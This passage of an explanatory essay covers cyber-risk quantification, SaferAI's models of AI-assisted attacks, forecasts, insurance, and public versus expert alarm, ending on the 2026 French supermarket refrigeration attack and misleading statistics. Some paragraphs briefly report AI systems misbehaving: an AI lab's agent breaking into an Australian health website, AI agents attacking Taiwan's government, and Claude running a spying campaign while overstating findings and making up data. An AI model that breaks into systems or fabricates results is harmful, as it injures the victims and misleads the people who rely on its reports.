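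FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), now probably the best-known quantitative method in the field, still multiplies estimates but breaks them into smaller parts. It divides risk into how often losses happen and how large they are. The frequency is the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds, much as in the four-factor formula, except that FAIR usually estimates the risk to one organisation. *Bayesian Cybersecurity Loss Forecasting*, an analyst's worked example, explains that the size of the loss is split into primary loss, which covers direct costs such as investigation, repairs and any ransom, and secondary loss, which covers fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Secondary losses can arrive years later and follow a different pattern, so a single figure for both would hide differences that a board would want to know about.

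### Median, mean and the worst 1%

FAIR analysts usually give each factor a range. The ranges below are invented for the same company, and each has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Factor | 90% range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 2 to 8 | 4 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% to 4% | 2% |
| Loss per successful attack | $100,000 to $10 million | $1 million |

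Multiplying the middle values gives the familiar $80,000. A *Monte Carlo simulation* instead lets a computer live through the year many thousands of times. Each time it draws a number of attempts and a chance of success from their ranges, decides at random whether any attack gets through, and draws a loss for each one that does. If the ranges follow lognormal curves, a common choice for quantities that can be many times larger than usual but never negative, the results settle at roughly these values:

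| | Original ranges | Twice as many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Years without any loss | 91% | 83% |
| Median year | $0 | $0 |
| Mean year | $250,000 | $510,000 |
| Loss that 1% of years exceed | $6 million | $10 million |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $14 million | $21 million |

The mean is three times the $80,000 because losses far above the middle of the range add more than losses far below it take away. More than half of the company's expected loss comes from the worst 1% of years. Doubling the attempts doubles the mean, but the company still loses nothing in the median year.

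The choice of cut-off also affects how serious the risk looks. Boards often see a figure called *value at risk*, such as the annual loss that a company would exceed in 5% of years. For this company it is about $900,000, which would look manageable to anyone who hadn't seen the $6 million figure.

The simulation's weak point is the top of its loss range. About one in eight successful attacks in it costs $5 million or more, which would be far too pessimistic for a typical small firm. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) collected 10,402 insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Among companies with revenue below $2 billion, 66 of 8,936 claims reached $5 million, or 0.7%. Among larger companies, 56 of 235 did, or 24%. The larger companies made fewer than 3% of these claims but nearly half of those that reached $5 million.

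Other data show much larger losses. Pain and Romanosky (2026), writing for the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, put the median yearly loss from a breach at nearly $3 million, up from $190,000 fifteen years earlier. The most expensive tenth of loss events averaged more than $28 million in 2024. With a median that high, many more than 0.7% of claims should reach $5 million. The two sets of figures can hardly describe the same kind of victim, and an analyst who picks the wrong one can misjudge losses by a factor of ten, even before accounting for AI.

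### Nine models of AI-assisted attack

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI applied this approach to AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, each with its own kind of attacker and target. It ranks attackers on the think tank RAND's scale, which runs from amateurs (level 1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (level 5).

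| Attackers (RAND level) | Attack | Estimated effect of late-2025 AI on yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs (1) | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Up, the largest increase |
| Small criminal groups (2) | Data theft with purchased passwords | Up |
| Small criminal groups (2) | Phishing for access to sell to other criminals | Up |
| Professional gangs (3) | Flooding websites with traffic | Up |
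| Professional gangs (3) | Ransomware at smaller companies | Up |
| Professional gangs (3) | Ransomware at large companies | Down |
| Capable states (4) | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Up |
| Capable states (4) | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Up |
| Leading states (5) | Espionage against a weapons maker | Down |

For the baselines, Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers' AI could not solve even the easiest of the study's test problems. Estimating the baselines took a lot of guesswork, as the model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies shows. They assumed that about 700 groups rent ransomware from the gangs that develop it, and that 200 of these groups are professional teams of around ten people. They then assumed that 40% of the 200 attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through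 a software flaw. This leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

The number of attempts was also hard to estimate. A calculation from staff time gave 150 a year per gang and one from past attacks gave 350, so they settled on 200. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack gave 6.4%, and they put the loss from a successful attack at about $0.8 million. The baseline is 10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

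They also checked whether the result made sense. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. If everyone who rents ransomware earned as much, the world total would be around $600 million, not far from the $813 million in ransom payments that the analysis company Chainalysis counted for 2024. This makes it less likely that the baseline for ransoms is far off, though it doesn't confirm any one of the guesses.

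To include AI in its estimates, the study had to link AI test scores to crime. It used Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains real flaws that companies had paid researchers to find. Estimators imagined an AI that could solve a given task and every easier one, and then estimated, for instance, how many gangs would attack or how often they would get in.

Placing real AI on that scale was awkward. The best agent had solved five of BountyBench's 47 tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. Murray and colleagues added up these ranks to get 113, then added ranks from the easiest task upwards (1 + 2 + 3 and so on), stopping at task 14 because the next would have taken the total past 113. They therefore treated the agent as unable to do anything harder than task 14, even though it had solved task 41. The scores also stood in for skills they barely measure.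 For example, Cybench informed the estimates for ransom negotiation because some of its puzzles involve encryption.

### Where the experts disagreed

Only the smaller-company ransomware model used human experts to estimate the effect of AI. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for each of 50 combinations of risk factor and task. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and gave a second round of estimates.

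The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% and these quantities have no such limit. But some of the disagreement was about how crime works, which neither benchmark can settle. Some experts argued that AI would let new gangs in. Others replied that technical skill was never the main barrier, since the LockBit gang had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, and that victims are reluctant to pay criminals with no reputation for keeping their word.

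The study also tested whether experts knew when to be unsure. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's should give a wider range. The correlation between the guess's distance from the others and the width of the range was 0.8 for some experts but as low as 0.08 for others, with an average of 0.38. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline, as if they had overlooked it.

For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the experts, playing five characters, including a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert then looked for implausible answers. Human panels take weeks or months, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that language models could make such estimates practical to repeat as threats change, and easier to audit.

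On the one risk model that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans'. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these gaps multiply, the humans' estimate of total uplift could be more than ten times the language model's. The two agreed most where the humans agreed with one another. Where the humans disagreed, the language model gave lower and more uniform estimates, and the study doesn't show that these were more accurate.

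The language model's own totals for smaller-company ransomware had enormous ranges:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve every task used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The $103 million can't be compared directly with the baseline of $102 million to judge whether AI added risk, because the baseline is a product of single numbers, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose mean is much higher. The study's comparison of means showed an increase.

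Means can also mislead. Estimated harm fell in two of the nine models, for two reasons according to the study. The language model predicted that the AI of 2025 would sometimes slow down or mislead skilled attackers. It also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower ones, which lowers the mean even if the median doesn't change. In the simulated company, narrowing the loss range to between $300,000 and $3.3 million would keep the median at $1 million but halve the mean loss. So the "seven out of nine" result partly reflects how a language model sets its ranges, and the two decreases are poor evidence that AI made anybody safer.

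Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and list most of these problems themselves. They assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders do nothing new in response. Both assumptions push the estimates up. They don't model extreme losses separately, which probably pushes the estimates down.

AI has also improved since the study, whose best model solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was close to the maximum score. On that benchmark, the second row of the table describes 2026 better than the first. Even that row may underestimate the number of attacks attempted. It gives a gang only a 5% chance of making more than about 700 attempts a year, whereas the hacker who used Cairn tried 1,200 websites in about three weeks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because breaking into a website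 is much less work than a full ransomware attack. But the study found that the number of attempts was not the main reason for higher risk in any of its nine risk models, partly because the language model expected gangs to hold back for fear of the police, which is hard to believe after the cases of 2026.

Despite its faults, the study is easier to correct than a red box on a risk matrix, because a critic can dispute the 29% or the 200 attempts and propose a different number.

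### What "unlikely" means

Intelligence agencies usually attach probabilities to words, a practice they learned from a mistake. In 1951 American analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had overseen the report, later asked the colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

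British agencies now use a fixed scale:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The gaps are deliberate and discourage arguments over whether something is 52% or 54% likely. On the slightly different American scale, "unlikely" covers 20% to 45%. Many readers would take the word to mean much rarer than one chance in three, so the scale only helps people who look it up.

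In May 2025 Britain's NCSC used these terms to assess the effect of AI up to 2027. It judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyberattacks more effective and efficient, and so increase the frequency and intensity of attacks. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve. It considered advanced attacks unlikely to be automated from start to finish before 2027.

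The last of these is the easiest to check, but it is still hard. The AI agents that attacked Taiwan's government in July 2026 chose many of their own steps, but people had picked the target and the methods were old. Whether the attack was "fully automated" and "advanced" depends on definitions the NCSC did not give. Even if it was, one such event wouldn't prove the NCSC wrong, because an event that an agency calls unlikely should still happen about three times in ten. Finding out whether the NCSC is well calibrated would take dozens of similar judgments, each with a clear outcome.

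The scale also covers only probability, so an "almost certain" increase could mean 5% more attacks or 500% more. The centre more recently reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which is just as vague because no scale defines "marked".

### What insurance prices reveal

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so their prices seem to be a good guide to what informed people believe. Cyber insurance prices rose steeply after the ransomware wave of 2020 and 2021 and peaked in 2022. The broker Howden put 2025 prices about a fifth below the peak, and they were still falling going into 2026. If AI were making attacks much more damaging, one might expect prices to rise.

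But the price of a policy includes more than expected claims. Suppose an insurer expects a typical customer to claim $6,000 a year, spends $3,000 on running costs and adds $5,000 for profit and the capital it must hold in reserve. The premium is $14,000. If AI raises expected claims by 20% to $7,200 while new competitors force the $5,000 down to $2,000, the premium falls by 13% to $12,200 even though the risk has grown. Something like this seems to have happened after 2022, when high prices attracted more insurers and capital into the market. Insurers had also begun to insist on precautions such as a second login check, so their customers became safer than companies in general. Insurance prices are therefore a poor guide to the risk faced by, for example, a hospital that can't get a policy.

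The contracts also exclude some of the worst cases. The drugmaker Merck and its property insurers fought for years over whether the NotPetya attack counted as an act of war, and they settled in 2024. Since 2023, the Lloyd's market has required cyber policies to exclude catastrophic state-backed attacks, so a low price for such a policy is not evidence that those attacks are improbable. Cyber policies usually last only a year, so an insurer that expects large losses in 2028 can keep prices low in 2026 and raise them later.

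AI exclusions are also easy to misread. In January 2026, standard wording became available to American insurers that want to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. It mainly concerns harm from a customer's own AI, such as a chatbot that defames somebody, so it doesn't show how insurers judge the risk from criminals who use AI. Some cyber insurers had added wording to confirm that their policies cover AI-assisted attacks.

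Insurers' models of extreme events may be more informative than their prices. These models start with systems that many customers share, such as a cloud provider or an operating system. They simulate thousands of years in which one of these systems fails or comes under attack, and add up all the claims for each year. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. No insurer has 200 years of cyberattack data, so estimates for the worst years come from engineers' and security experts' judgment about what could go wrong.

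Such judgment can still rule things out. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* works backwards from a loss of $100 billion. That would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, at a cost of around $140 per person per day. Such a blackout would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. The study found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make this possible. The main limit seems to be the attackers' ability to run such a large operation. A model that is very good at writing exploits should therefore raise the estimated likelihood of this disaster less than that of a disaster a single exploit could start.

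The insurance industry has an interest in more people taking the risk seriously. The Geneva Association (2026) considers cyber insurance an underused way to improve companies' security, particularly at smaller firms, and that may be right. The industry's interest might lead it to overstate the risk, but it would not explain reports of falling prices.

### How good are the forecasts?

Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, whose own forecasts were bolder than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached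 94% by September.

Forecasts of hacking skill were wrong in the same direction. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 people per round. A worm is a malicious program that spreads by itself, like NotPetya. The hardest part of making a very destructive worm is developing what they call an elite exploit, which works on widely used software, gives the attacker far-reaching control and needs no mistake by a user. They asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one within three months. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029. After Claude Mythos Preview, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates looked conservative, though they did not think AI had reached that point, because nobody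 had released a model of that strength without safeguards.

Damage also depends on criminals' motives, their ability to collect money and how quickly defenders react, so forecasters are not necessarily underestimating it too. When PHP2Shell leaked, people were right that AI could produce a working exploit, but their prediction that millions of sites would be compromised did not come true, at least in the first days.

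Respondents to the survey forecast whether a data-destroying worm would cost at least $10 billion in 2026. Their forecasts show how little evidence there is for estimating damage.

| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI stops improving | about 12% | about 5% |
| AI gives many hackers elite exploits | 41% | 15% |

Halstead and Righetti count two worms since 2009 that did at least $1 billion in damage, WannaCry and NotPetya, and only NotPetya reached $10 billion. One $10 billion event in 17 years suggests a yearly chance of about 6%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 29%, which is too wide to show whether the experts or the superforecasters had the better baseline.

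The respondents also contradicted themselves. Their answers about single large worms implied expected losses of $1 billion to $2.4 billion a year without better AI. When they assigned probabilities to different amounts of total damage, the expected losses were about ten times as high. Much of the difference can come from tiny probabilities. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of annual damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If such a year cost $3 trillion, that answer alone would add $3 billion to the expected annual loss, three times the group's entire estimate by the other method. Few people can intuitively distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but here the difference changes the expected loss by $2.7 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti found the higher totals implausible and gave them less weight.

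The end of 2026 will not settle who was right either. The first row of the table assumes that AI stopped improving, which it did not. The second assumes a breakthrough that nobody has shown to have happened under the survey's strict definition. Because neither condition was met, strictly speaking nobody can score either forecast.

Even unconditional forecasts of rare disasters are almost impossible to test. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a $100 billion cyberattack at 1% and another puts it at 2%. The second expects twice as much harm, which could justify billions in extra spending. Each year without such an attack favours the first forecaster, but only by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.98, or about 1%. It would take 227 such years in a row for the evidence to favour the first by ten to one, and attackers, software and AI would have changed radically long before then.

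Forecasts of frequent events are easier to test. Forecasters can predict how many vulnerabilities attackers will exploit next quarter, how soon after a patch the first attack will come, or what share of insured companies will make a claim, and then check the results within months. A forecaster who keeps getting these wrong has probably misunderstood how attacks work, while one who gets them right has earned some trust about ordinary losses. But only 122 of the thousands of claims in NetDiligence's data were for $5 million or more, and even a perfect record on smaller claims wouldn't show whether the chance of another attack like NotPetya is 5% or 12%.

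## Why does public alarm differ from expert assessment?

Experience seldom shows who is right about rare disasters, so psychology, rhetoric and self-interest strongly influence how much people, including experts, fear them. Surveys only partly support the usual picture of a frightened public and calm experts.

### How large is the gap?

MITRE and the polling company Harris asked American adults about AI in July 2023, and ISC2, an association of security professionals, surveyed its members a few months later. Also in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2024 the Pew Research Center put the same questions to the public and to AI experts.

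| Survey | Respondents | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE and Harris, 2023 | 2,063 American adults | Use of AI in cyberattacks | 80% concerned |
| ISC2, 2023 | 1,123 security professionals | Use of AI for cyberattacks or other malicious purposes | 75% at least moderately concerned |
| Pew, 2024 | 5,410 American adults | Growing use of AI in daily life | 51% more concerned than excited |
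| Pew, 2024 | 1,013 AI experts | Growing use of AI in daily life | 15% more concerned than excited |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Dangerous groups making powerful tools with AI | 73% substantially or extremely concerned |

The public and security professionals seem about equally worried about AI-enabled attacks. A five-point difference would probably not be due to chance if both samples were random, but ISC2 heard only from members who chose to answer, and the two surveys used different scales.

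The large gap between public and expert concern, 51% against 15%, is about AI in general. Someone worried about losing their job to AI could have counted as concerned whatever they thought about hackers, and most AI experts don't work in security. AI researchers were also quite concerned when Grace and colleagues asked about misuse, although the question used an engineered biological virus as its example.

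On some questions, experts have been very alarmed. In 2014, Pew and Elon University asked about 1,600 technology experts whether a major cyberattack would cause widespread harm to a nation by 2025, meaning significant loss of life or losses in the tens of billions of dollars. Sixty-one percent said yes. No attack clearly met that standard, since even NotPetya's $10 billion in damage was spread across many countries. In the more recent survey about destructive worms, cybersecurity experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters.

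People who work in security may differ from everyone else mainly in what they fear. The World Economic Forum surveyed about 800 business and security leaders for its 2026 outlook. Chief executives ranked online fraud as their biggest cyber concern and weaknesses in AI systems second, while heads of security ranked ransomware first and attacks through suppliers second. Security professionals also find it hard to tell how much AI has already added to the threat. In the ISC2 survey, 54% had noticed a substantial increase in threats over the previous six months, but only 13% could confidently link it to AI.

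Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, said the threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks was less bad than people want to imagine but "worse than most people realise" (Wilson, *The AI cyber threat is already here*, Financial Times, 2026). He is one of many practitioners who think AI executives' worst-case scenarios distract people from what criminals and governments are already doing with AI.

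All of these surveys predate the hacking agents of 2026, so both groups may well be more worried now.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The best-known research on why lay people and experts rank dangers differently is much older than the internet. In 1979 the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of lay people and 15 risk experts to rank 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. These are some of the ranks:

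| | League of Women Voters | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused per year. The lay groups' rankings didn't, partly because they didn't know the death tolls. But they also ranked nuclear power first despite thinking it killed very few people in an average year, because they imagined a disaster that would kill huge numbers.

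In later work, Slovic found that two sets of qualities explain much of the difference in how people perceive hazards. People feel *dread* about dangers that seem catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary. They also worry about dangers that seem *unfamiliar* because they are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Dread was more closely linked to how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

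Slovic's early studies did not cover AI, but an attack run by AI agents would probably score high on both of his factors, dread and unfamiliarity. The victims don't choose the risk, they can't see the intruder, and even the people who built the model can't fully explain what it does. An ordinary invoice scam has almost none of these qualities, although business email compromise, which includes such scams, cost Americans $3 billion in 2025.

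The lay groups had some reason to focus on the worst year. When rare, very large losses account for much of the risk, an average year is a poor guide to the danger. Their weak point was probability, because imagining a disaster does not show how likely it is.

Slovic's theory also predicts individuals' fears less well than the rankings suggest. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the theory fits well because researchers average the answers of whole groups, and that it explains only about a fifth of the differences between individuals' fears. It can therefore help explain why AI attacks frighten people more than invoice scams do, but it is much less useful for explaining why some people fear AI attacks more than others do.

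People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the *availability heuristic*. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people thought that accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 16 times as many. Unlike most deaths from disease, accidents make the news. Similarly, a burning supermarket freezer is easier to remember than a thousand altered invoices. The same habit can also lead people to fear too little, because they struggle to take seriously a kind of disaster that has never happened.

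Experiments suggest that people respond to the consequences of a cyberattack, not just to the word. Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel mock television reports of cyber and conventional attacks on critical infrastructure. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for military retaliation, and anger explained that support better than fear did. But in earlier Israeli experiments by Michael Gross and colleagues, news of a cyberattack raised anxiety even when nobody died.

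These experiments measured people's reactions just after they had seen the reports, and those reactions may fade within days. They also didn't test whether AI's involvement affects how people react. A researcher could test that by showing two groups reports that are identical except that only one mentions AI.

### Predictions of doom

Warnings of cyber catastrophe go back to at least 1991, when the writer Winn Schwartau told the US Congress of the danger of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in 2012. Sean Lawson, a communication scholar who has studied this rhetoric for more than a decade, calls such predictions "cyber-doom".

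In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), Lawson compared cyber-doom scenarios with the history of wartime bombing, large blackouts and natural disasters. These events often did terrible damage, but they seldom caused the mass panic and social collapse that the scenarios assume. Lawson concluded that governments that plan around imaginary collapses are likely to choose the wrong policies, such as putting the military in charge of problems that local authorities and repair crews handle better.

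Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins made a related argument in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011). They accused American officials and commentators of *threat inflation*, which means raising more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. They compared the debate to the one before the invasion of Iraq, because the public again had to trust claims it couldn't check. They also noted that defence contractors stood to gain from cybersecurity spending.

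Brito and Watkins's complaint about evidence holds up well, and it also applies to the December announcement about weaknesses in cryptography, whose details remain secret. But a claim that outsiders can't check may still be true. NotPetya came six years after their paper, so the people they criticised were right to expect some very costly attacks.

The 35 years without a digital Pearl Harbor are decent evidence that one was unlikely with the tools available then. They are much weaker evidence about the next few years, because an attack that needed hundreds of skilled people in 2012 may need far fewer now.

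### The refrigerators that AI did not obviously hack

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers took over refrigeration controls at about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets. Some units reached 50°C for about six hours, according to Associated Press' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026), and some overheated and caught fire. The Intermarché chain reported losses of "tens of millions of euros" in a single day, while one supermarket owner thought the nationwide cost could be tens of millions.

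Finance Minister Roland Lescure said the attack posed no risk to France's food supply but "touches the heart of our food security". Slovic observed that even a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. That reaction can be reasonable, but here many people took the attack as a sign about AI.

Two days after the attack, Charlton and Durbin (2026) wrote in *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems* that it was unclear whether AI had played a part. They quoted Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor, who said the attack might have come from an AI lab's experiment, as OpenAI's break-in at the Australian health website had. He also said people should "absolutely" expect more such attacks because of AI. On 22 October Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI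 companies, wrote that AI agents "may have" helped the attackers.

Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, replied to both the next day and identified four tactics familiar from earlier cyber-doom stories.

*Conflation* means presenting different threats as a single large threat. Marcus listed the refrigerators alongside AI agents accessing American bank accounts, attacks in Japan that the government thinks may have involved Chinese models, a Latin American "Cybercartel" and deepfakes. Lawson points out that such a broad threat is hard to respond to. Replacing old refrigeration controllers, for example, would do nothing about deepfakes.

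*Strategic ambiguity* leaves the audience to fill in a frightening detail. Lawson's example is Marcus's "may have", and the page Marcus linked to as support didn't mention AI agents. Honest writers also use "may" when they don't know, so it helps to ask whether the writer gives any reason for the suspicion. Marcus didn't, at least for the refrigerators. Chandrasekaran did, since an AI agent had broken into a government website that summer, but the reason was weak.

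*Appropriation* originally meant using alarm about some other kind of disaster to warn about cyberattacks. Lawson extends the term to include using an ordinary cyberattack to warn about AI. His criticism of the Associated Press is fair, although its reporters began by saying that AI's role was unclear. They also quoted Christopher Whyte, a homeland security researcher, who said that such an attack was "not too difficult" and that Iran and other states had been attacking similar equipment for years.

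*Determinism* means presenting a possible future as certain. Lawson's case is weakest here, because a confident prediction can still be right. Chandrasekaran's prediction fits the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC has since reported. Its weakness is that it gave no number or date, so almost any increase would have confirmed it.

The people Lawson criticised also wrote or spoke before anyone had publicly identified the attackers. François Deruty, a former operations director at the French cybersecurity agency, told the Associated Press that the culprit could be anyone from a state to a disgruntled student. With so many possibilities open, it was not absurd to suggest an AI experiment gone wrong. Marcus's main point, that regulators should look beyond the most advanced models, doesn't depend on the refrigerators, and attackers' use of cheap open models supports it. The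 word "tactic" also implies an intention to frighten, which is hard to prove from the wording of an article.

On 9 November the French government blamed the supermarket fridge hack on hackers tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that investigators found internet addresses linked to Iran, traces of Farsi and methods that matched one group's earlier campaigns. Its account of the evidence doesn't mention AI. In *French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks*, Satter and Stargardter (2026) could not establish exactly how the French had reached their conclusion. Iran routinely denies carrying out such attacks.

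The hackers may still have used AI for something, such as translating French manuals. Politico, as quoted by Lawson, reported that most hackers increasingly use AI but that those behind the French attack most likely used traditional methods against devices needlessly exposed to the internet. The maker of many of the affected units said several were obsolete or running outdated software. If the attack was as easy as experts thought, AI could have added little, and most of the damage counts as baseline risk.

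Press coverage continued to link the freezer attacks to AI after the evidence about Iran emerged. On 2 November a second wave hit shops in several other countries, including more than 50 shops in Belgium, according to Martin's *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (2026). The next day, Euronews' *Why are supermarket freezers being hacked across Europe?* (2026) had a page title about whether AI "could" make the problem worse and a summary about why it "will". Nearly two weeks after France blamed Iran, Wilson's article about the AI threat carried the subheading "The freezer war is just a start".

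### Two numbers that went wrong

In 2025 researchers from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security published a report claiming that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI, based on an analysis of more than 2,800 incidents. Several well-known security researchers ridiculed the claim, and MIT Sloan took the report down.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* gives a plausible explanation of the error. The report seems to have counted any gang known to have used AI for anything as also using it to make its malware. Suppose five gangs carry out 100 attacks each, and four of the gangs each use a chatbot in one attack. Counting every attack by those four gangs as AI-enabled gives 400 out of 500, or 80%, even though only four attacks, or 0.8%, involved AI.

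The true share in 2025 is unknown, because victims usually can't see what tools an attacker used.

The second number comes from a sound finding by Verizon that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, whether or not attackers used AI. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), put AI and the 31% in the same sentence by adding the phrase "in an AI world", which gave no further information. The next sentence said that attackers were using AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months.

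Hackread went further in the headline of *Verizon DBIR*, claiming that AI had helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of recent breaches. The 31% figure originally described how attackers got in, not whether they used AI. On 22 May, three days after the press release, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, gave the claim government backing by publishing a similar headline and citing Hackread as its source.

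The mistake could spread through this chain without anyone lying. Hackread's and ThaiCERT's articles both give the 31% correctly in their text, so anyone who read past the headlines could have noticed the mistake. But many people read only headlines, and a reader who found the claim on two sites might think that one confirmed the other.

Both errors link AI to attacks without evidence that anyone used it. Errors in the other direction are less likely to become well known, because a report that AI played no visible part in most breaches is less newsworthy.

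### Who gains from fear, and who gains from calm

Security companies sell more when customers are frightened. Hackread asked three executives about Verizon's findings, and all three recommended something close to what their companies offer. Trey Ford of Bugcrowd, which sells continuous security testing, said that occasional tests can't keep up with attackers. Mika Aalto of Hoxhunt, which trains employees, stressed security culture, though he also called the year's lesson "refinement, not revolution". Matthew Hartman of Merlin Group, which invests in security products, criticised periodic assessments and "siloed tools".

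Hartman is also the former official who told Johnson in September that companies could manage harmful AI behaviour with monitoring and limited permissions. The two statements are consistent, since attacks can be faster and still manageable. But someone who had read only one of them might have taken him for an alarmist or a sceptic, depending on which.

AI companies have mixed incentives. A warning that a model can hack almost anything also advertises the model, and some AI companies sell defences too. Shares in security companies fell sharply in February 2026 after Anthropic introduced a security product, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). But AI companies also have a reason to play down the danger, because they could face lawsuits and regulation if their models help criminals or break into government websites.

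Journalists compete for attention. One issue of Axios led with an item headlined "What a catastrophic AI cyberattack will look like", which opened by describing hospitals shutting down and cities losing power. Describing a worst case can help people prepare for it, but the word "will" in the headline presents this scenario as a forecast.

Critics of AI companies benefit when their predictions come true, and Marcus presented the October attacks as proof that he had correctly predicted a "perfect storm". Critics of alarm also have interests. Lawson has built part of his career on studying exaggerated cyber threats. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade complained to Johnson about people using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". He works for SentinelOne, which needs its customers to believe that security products still work.

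People on every side have interests at stake, so a speaker's motive affects how much weight a statement deserves on its own, but doesn't show that the statement is wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that AI-enabled attacks rose sharply last year. A security company would announce a sharp rise with 95% probability if it had happened and 80% probability if it hadn't. Its announcement should then raise the estimate only to 54%. If the company instead announced that there had been no sharp rise, the estimate should fall to 20%, because a company that benefits from fear would rarely say so unless it were true. In neither case is the company's motive a reason to believe the opposite of what it says.

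People at security companies sometimes argue against their employers' commercial interest. In Tech Monitor, David Sancho of Trend Micro argued that recent reports had exaggerated what attackers could do with AI. The Infosecurity Magazine article shares so many of his arguments and examples that the two should count as one opinion.

Both articles also doubted Anthropic's November 2025 report that a Chinese state group had used Claude to run most of a spying campaign. The report contained no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own systems, which is a good reason for caution. Michał Woźniak, an independent security expert quoted in Tech Monitor, called what Anthropic described "fancy automation, nothing else". But Anthropic had admitted that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, an admission unlikely to help sell the product. The attack on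 Taiwan's government in July 2026, which a different company documented, has since made Anthropic's account more believable.

### When calm is the mistake

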